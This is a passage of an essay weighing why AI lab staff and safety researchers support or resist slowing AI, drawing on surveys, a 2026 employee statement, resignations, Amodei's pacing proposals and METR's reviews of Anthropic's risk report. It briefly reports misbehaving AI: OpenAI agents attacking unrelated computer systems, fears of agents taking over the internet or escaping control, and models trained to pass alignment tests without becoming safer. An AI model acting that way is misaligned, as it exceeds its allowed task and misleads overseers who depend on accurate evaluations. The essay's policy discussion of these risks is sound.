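The organizers also asked which problems deserved more resources. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort to prevent people from using AI to seize power. Respondents also clearly supported "better futures" work, which aims to make the future good as well as to avoid disaster. This was the closest the organizers came to asking about benefits, but a researcher who favors restraint could also support such work.

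One respondent wanted to add a category for an "AI slowdown/pause/moratorium" and give it much more money. Even this category combines slowing, pausing and halting AI development. When respondents could name up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15 percent chose technical safety research, while advocacy and policy were near the top. Leaders who think rules and public opinion now matter most might want to use them to stop AI or to build it safely.

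### AI researchers in general

A team at University College London ran a much larger survey in June and July 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes answers from 4,260 people in 92 countries who had written papers on AI. More than three-quarters worked at universities or research organizations.

According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 54 percent of these researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 percent thought the two were about equal, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. From a list of possible benefits, 75 percent chose better access to education, 72 percent chose easier jobs, and 57 percent chose better access to health care. The list came from a survey of the British public and described fairly ordinary uses of AI, which are much more modest than Amodei's hope of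 ending most diseases. If most AI researchers expect AI to do more good than harm, that expectation alone can't explain why a few of them work on safety.

Some people who hoped for AI's benefits did not want it developed quickly. About 40 percent of respondents disagreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible", and 29 percent agreed. 51 percent thought AGI was inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. The team's full report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists this sense of inevitability among its main findings.

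Respondents who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to want fast development. That preference doesn't follow from the argument that careful people should help build AI because it is coming anyway, which gives no reason for everyone to hurry. Perhaps researchers who are impressed by AI tend to think both that AGI is coming and that it will be good. Those who considered AGI inevitable were also more likely to name extinction or alignment as their greatest worry, though only 5 percent did, compared with 1 percent of those who doubted that it was inevitable. O'Donovan's team didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had quite different systems in mind.

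The team asked everyone, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 AI researchers who wrote something, 3.4 percent named existential risk and 4 percent named alignment and control. Another 1 percent, about 37 people, were most worried that progress might stall or pause. That figure may understate concern about delay, because someone who thinks about patients waiting for a cure might regard that as a worry about medicine rather than AI.

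An older survey asked about speed in a more useful way. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, and told them to assume that any change "affects all projects equally":

- much slower: 5 percent
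- somewhat slower: 30 percent
- the current speed: 27 percent
- somewhat faster: 23 percent
- much faster: 16 percent.

The assumption that everyone speeds up together removes the fear of falling behind. A researcher who wants her lab to hurry only because its rivals are hurrying would have no reason to choose "faster". Yet 39 percent of respondents did, so they must have had another reason, which could have been the prospect of cures or wealth, scientific curiosity, or a belief that the risks were small. Asking safety researchers the same question would reveal a good deal about how many of them want speed for reasons other than competition.

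The answers are now mainly of historical interest, because "current speed" meant the speed of 2023. As a group, respondents did not see an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task until 2047. But the survey shows that researchers outside the safety community also often have both hopes and fears about AI. Of the researchers who thought advanced AI was more likely to be good than bad, 48 percent still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The share who wanted society to give safety research higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023.

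### Different conversations at labs and universities

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or nonprofits. The sample wasn't limited to safety researchers, but 20 of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

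Lab staff mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work. They discussed the possibility regularly and said their leaders encouraged them to. Academics more often expected major obstacles, and some had hardly thought about it. One PhD student said that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Lab staff may take the idea more seriously because they see how fast the models improve. Participants also mentioned that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for labs. Critics added that labs have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. The interviews can't show how much each explanation contributes. Any comparison of motives has the same problem, since lab staff might be more hopeful about AI because of what they have seen there, or might have joined because they were already hopeful.

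The participants disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed, but almost all of them supported making AI development more transparent. One lab researcher feared that a limit on automated research might mean "actively harming ourselves" by banning future progress. Participants rarely mentioned lost progress as a drawback of restraint elsewhere in the study, and this researcher didn't say which benefits he had in mind.

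### The missing question

Field and colleagues began each interview by asking what had brought the participant to their research and what motivated them, but don't report how many participants gave each answer. Many participants weren't safety researchers. In the other studies, respondents mostly gave opinions about AI rather than reasons for choosing their work.

A survey could ask safety researchers directly: "Which of these comes closest to your main reason for working on AI safety?"

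- I want people to enjoy the benefits of advanced AI, and safety work helps make that possible.
- Other people will build advanced AI anyway, and I want it to do less harm.
- I want people to stop or long delay advanced AI, and my work helps make the case.
- I find the work interesting, or it is good for my career.
- I have another reason.

A second question would check answers to the first: "If nobody else were going to build advanced AI, would you want people to build it?" Respondents could choose "yes, within about ten years," "yes, but only after researchers have shown it to be safe, however long that takes," or "no, never."

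Judging by their writing, Amodei would probably choose the first reason and want AI within ten years. Carlsmith would choose the second and wait for better evidence of safety, and Elmore would choose the third. A researcher who chose the first reason but never wanted AI built would contradict herself, which would suggest she had picked the answer that sounded best.

That temptation is hard to remove. Helping sick people is a more flattering reason than earning a high salary, and most people have several reasons at once. Survey designers could reduce the problem by asking people to explain their motives in their own words before showing them a list, putting the options in random order, and asking for a second reason.

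### Who answers and who stays silent

Everyone in these studies volunteered, and most people who were invited did not take part. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who opened the survey, but they used answers from only 4,260 people, or 4.3 percent of those they emailed. They assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply.

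Some people decline to take a survey because of its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, was among about 20,000 people Grace and colleagues invited to take theirs. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the survey and declined because he thought many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who fear extinction from AI. In some questions, for example, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine better than people at every task. If others declined for the same reason, the survey overstates how many AI researchers fear extinction.

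The results of surveys of safety researchers depend heavily on who hears about them. A reader of the 2024 alignment survey suspected that mostly junior people had filled it in. The company that ran it replied that about 80 percent of the alignment researchers who responded had funding for their work and about 75 percent had done it for more than a year. Those figures rule out a sample made up mainly of beginners, but the sample may still have included too few senior people. A commenter on the 2026 survey of leaders thought the guests represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking about existential risk. Another said a good sample should include groups such as MIRI, pause campaigners, academics and Anthropic.

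Staff at frontier labs are the hardest to study. Three experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the safety community was too close to the labs, where researchers might have an interest in their company winning. Contracts limit what employees can say about their employers, in some cases for life. A cautious employee might hide her doubts about the company's work, or hide her enthusiasm for AI from friends who think the work is immoral.

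*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, calls for a survey asking lab employees whether they would stop capability work for some months if enough colleagues at every lab did the same. The survey would be hard to run. The organizers would have to confirm that each respondent worked at a lab without letting the employer find out, and the author knows of no risk-free way to do that through a work email address. Losing a job might mean losing income, and foreign staff on some American visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. A university would also probably have to review the ethics of the survey.

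All the surveys and interviews described here took place before July 2026, when lab employees published their statement on slowing AI (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In 2024, most alignment researchers in the company's survey didn't expect AGI within five years. A researcher who opposed a pause then because the danger seemed distant might support one now, even if she wants the same things from AI as before.

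## What lab staff have signed, given up and promised

In 2026, some lab staff and executives gave up shares or let outsiders publish their company's weaknesses. These acts require more sacrifice than answering a survey, which requires almost none. An act is better evidence of a motive when it requires more sacrifice and when fewer other motives would lead someone to do the same. The most common of the year's acts is the weakest evidence by this standard.

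### The July statement

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" as companies automate AI development.

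The lab staff who signed the open letter wanted the US to have a way to pace AI in case the technology outran the people building it, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Stan counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 a day later. The signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google. Elon Musk's AI company was not represented.

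Mowshowitz quotes a tally by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The LinkedIn totals probably include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers, so the share of researchers who signed was likely higher. Staff who hadn't signed weren't necessarily opposed, since the statement had been public for less than a day.

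Most signatories worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, where signing carried little risk because both companies endorsed the statement. The July signatories also asked a government for help and didn't ask their employers to do anything. One reader of Mowshowitz's post contrasted this with the letter in which OpenAI's staff put pressure on their own company and got the board to bring Altman back.

A researcher could sign for any of several reasons. If she builds AI for its benefits, she may want a way to slow down because a disaster would destroy those benefits. If she builds it only because rivals do, a slowdown that binds everyone would let her stop. If she cares mostly about her shares, she loses little by signing, since her company would slow down only when its competitors did.

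The personal comments are more revealing. An OpenAI employee who supports pacing and posts as viemccoy told accelerationist followers, "I stand with you on the side of eliminating death and disease", and promised to fight any attempt at a permanent pause. The reason given is almost entirely about AI's benefits.

Others hardly mentioned benefits. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, wrote that the world is in a deadly race that nobody will quit on their own, so people have to coordinate to survive. Micah Carroll, who prepares for misaligned AI at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Xerxes, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, wanted the option of slowing down because nobody can yet test whether an AI "will keep behaving well when it matters". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether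 a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now half wishes it were harder.

These people signed the same sentence but want quite different things. Carroll can imagine needing an indefinite ban, which viemccoy would fight. Only 76 of the first 1,171 signatories had left a comment on the statement's website, so nobody knows how common each view is.

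Soares, of MIRI, was glad the statement existed but thought it played down the danger. He objected to the words "To realize AI's potential", because AI also has the potential to wipe people out, and he would have asked for an option to stop. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilization is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that if they disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signatories. If he was right, many signatories wanted AI development to continue, which their signatures alone did not show.

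### A resignation before the shares vested

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

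By Stanciuc's account, he thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure they were under, but he didn't call it fake. He said that researchers see the danger and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes his reason: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also sometimes sensed excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

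Anthropic's employees must stay six months before their shares vest, and Coxon left after four. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, presumably with their shares already vested. Because Coxon left before his shares vested, he no longer gains if investors value Anthropic more highly, which also counts against the view that lab staff talk about extinction to make their products look powerful.

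He still owns shares in OpenAI. Someone trying to raise the company's value would probably not call it irresponsible, though a skeptic could say that frightening talk raises the value of every AI company.

Money was evidently not enough to keep Coxon at Anthropic. He had also stopped accepting inevitability as a reason, at least for doing this work himself. But his resignation doesn't show whether he wants advanced AI to exist. He could have made the same complaints about private companies whether he wanted governments to build it carefully or wanted nobody to build it.

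### Agreeing and staying

Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company wasn't clearly on track to find one.

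He had held similar views for some time. In November 2025 he published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a version of a document he had written for colleagues at Anthropic. He considered most current models fairly well aligned. He thought the choice between what Claude 3 Opus and what a median human would want after long reflection would be close, and that he would probably choose Claude. But he was very worried about later models. He had raised these worries inside the company first, so he was probably not performing for outsiders.

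Self-interest is a poor explanation for Hubinger's admission, which was awkward for a company preparing to sell shares, but it might help explain why he stays. Stanciuc thinks Hubinger has accepted the argument Coxon rejected, that if one lab stopped alone, whoever is least worried would take the lead. That is a reasonable guess, but Hubinger doesn't mention rivals, cures or his career in the passages Stanciuc quotes.

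The two men's jobs may matter as much as their beliefs, since two people with the same hopes and fears could reasonably make different choices about leaving if they do different work. When a pretraining researcher leaves, Anthropic loses someone who makes its models more capable, whereas if Hubinger left, it would lose someone who tries to make them safe.

Some critics think worried staff should quit, whatever their role. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, calls this position "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" and objects that it includes no plan for if the race continues. He hopes for a global pause lasting decades, but his fallback plan depends on careful companies with good alignment teams, and those teams need staff. So an employee could want a decades-long pause, as many restraint-minded researchers do, and still have a reason to stay at a lab.

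### Why Amodei came to favor slowing down

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because labs would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very well. He writes that slowing down to make them safer would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He describes today's models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Like Bostrom, he expects safety research to go much better once researchers have a powerful system to study.

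Two developments convinced Amodei that labs should now slow down. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been improving much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. A large group of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that were equally misaligned could take over the entire internet.

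Amodei proposed three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic would do this immediately, whatever other labs did.
- **Democratic coordination:** labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
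- **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Of the three, only the evaluators would clearly place a burden on Anthropic that its competitors might not share. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

He would also limit any slowdown because of rivals. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes him as saying that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. If that lead is shorter than the extra year or two he hopes for, the world can get that time only if China agrees to slow down too.

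By Amodei's account, his hopes for medicine stayed the same and he changed his policy because his beliefs about the technology changed. Haas would expect this of someone driven by values. Competitive self-interest would explain the dates equally well, though. In 2023 Anthropic was trying to catch up with OpenAI, and a pause might have kept it behind. By September 2026 it was ahead, and a slowdown might help it stay there.

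The best way to tell which explanation is right would be to see what Anthropic does when it has to slow down alone. There is a little evidence. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, after several incidents in which models misbehaved, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. This presumably delayed them, but after such public failures they may have felt they had little choice.

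### The other chief executives respond

Within nine hours, the heads of three rival labs had endorsed Amodei's essay. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that labs need to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chair, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. In an interview released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

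Karnofsky's defense of working at Anthropic relied on his claim that too many people in the industry don't want to slow down. That claim still holds if these executives don't mean what they wrote in their endorsements. If they do mean it, the claim is no longer true of the people who run the largest American labs, and the argument that advanced AI is inevitable would depend mostly on China.

Endorsing something on social media takes little effort. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their support for pacing was just "another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Berkowitz thinks publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown, since Congress was alarmed and Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal.

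### Who would gain from a slowdown

EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests other ways the leading labs might benefit from a slowdown. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, from catching up. Labs that have spent enormous sums on their models could concentrate on making money from them. A slowdown could also give labs an excuse if their models stopped improving.

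The last suggestion fits 2026 badly, because AI was improving faster than before. The others are plausible, but they don't show that anyone was insincere, since a slowdown could both make AI safer and help the leading companies.

Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But Karpf thinks this concern comes second to Amodei's commercial ambitions. He argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing less than six weeks later. Amodei could answer that the company needs investors' money to stay at the frontier.

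Altman should do better than Amodei on Karpf's own test, because OpenAI did put off its listing. Yet Karpf trusts Altman much less. He may be right to, since a company losing ground to a competitor can have commercial reasons to wait, and OpenAI can still sell shares later. But his distrust also suggests that people decide whom to trust before they interpret the conduct. Karpf says much the same about the essay, which he thinks nobody can read neutrally.

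On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

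Companies that already had a secret agreement would be unlikely to ask publicly for permission to talk. But the suit does add some legal risk to endorsing a slowdown, and labs that would rather not coordinate can cite it as a respectable excuse.

### Outsiders at the labs

On October 15, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's, a step Amodei had promised it would take alone. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Under the terms in its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

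OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

OpenAI's move is what Amodei would expect from a race to the top, though letting evaluators in is unlikely to lose a company many customers. Neither company has made the same kind of open-ended commitment to slow down alone.

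Self-interest and a desire for AI's benefits both explain fairly well why a company would let in outside evaluators. Doing so may win over regulators and investors, and a researcher who wants AI to help find cures has good reason to prevent an accident that would turn the public against it.

Karpf expects the arrangement to fail unless governments enforce it. Bank examiners have power because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose huge fines. He argues that if evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn about the same, the money will come from people who are deeply invested in the company. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants governments to require evaluators at the other frontier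 labs.

Cotra worries instead that evaluators can verify a company's claim only if it is precise enough to check, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those tests without making them any safer.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and its findings are good outside evidence on whether the company acts on its stated concerns. The company raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automatic filters) that guard against known chemical and biological weapons.

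Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in every situation without anyone knowing. If they were, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Avoiding one therefore depends a lot on the models being well-behaved or not very dangerous in the first place.

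In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

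Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts. METR worked only from the company's internal report, under terms agreed before the October announcement.

The review counts against Amodei's belief that a careful lab can make AI safe, since METR gave most of the credit to the models' limits and Anthropic is working to remove those limits. The staff may still be sincere. A company that cared only about its image would probably not have allowed such a harsh review. METR's findings fit a company that takes the danger seriously and doesn't yet know how to deal with it, which is roughly how Hubinger described Anthropic in September.

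In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered AI that automates AI research. This time METR had extensive confidential data. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR published this ten days after Anthropic filed to sell shares. So far, the evaluators don't seem as tame as Karpf fears. But METR can only publish its disagreement, and Anthropic can revise its own thresholds, as it did for automated research before the August report.

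### Five principles for a law

Amodei's November essay set out the beginnings of a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models and accept tests, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and would control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily. He still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable".

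A speed limit on self-improvement would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, and the company has told investors that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't get AI to improve AI. Asking for such a limit is therefore better evidence of concern than asking for rules that only others would find hard to meet. But the details of a proposal also matter. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a draft bill that had leaked from the company. It was stronger than the bill it was based on in some ways and weaker in others, and it would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than nothing.

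Mowshowitz finds Anthropic frustrating because it sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do admirable things and at other times disappoints him deeply. He thinks people's opinion of it depends on how hard they believe it is to make AI safe. Anthropic looks good if competent, caring management is enough, but he thinks things look grim for everyone if the problem is much harder than that.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) tries to infer the company's plan from its conduct. CA23 thinks Anthropic means to race to build the most capable AI it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then let AI improve itself rapidly and gamble on a single decisive action to secure the future. CA23 thinks the company probably improves its competitors' safety practices, but expects its lead to be less than a month.

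Someone who intended to pause at the last moment and someone who cared only about profit would both race now, and would act differently only when the time came to pause. Anthropic has promised to hold back dangerous models while it is well ahead, but if CA23 is right about the size of its lead, the company could keep that promise and still hardly pause at all.
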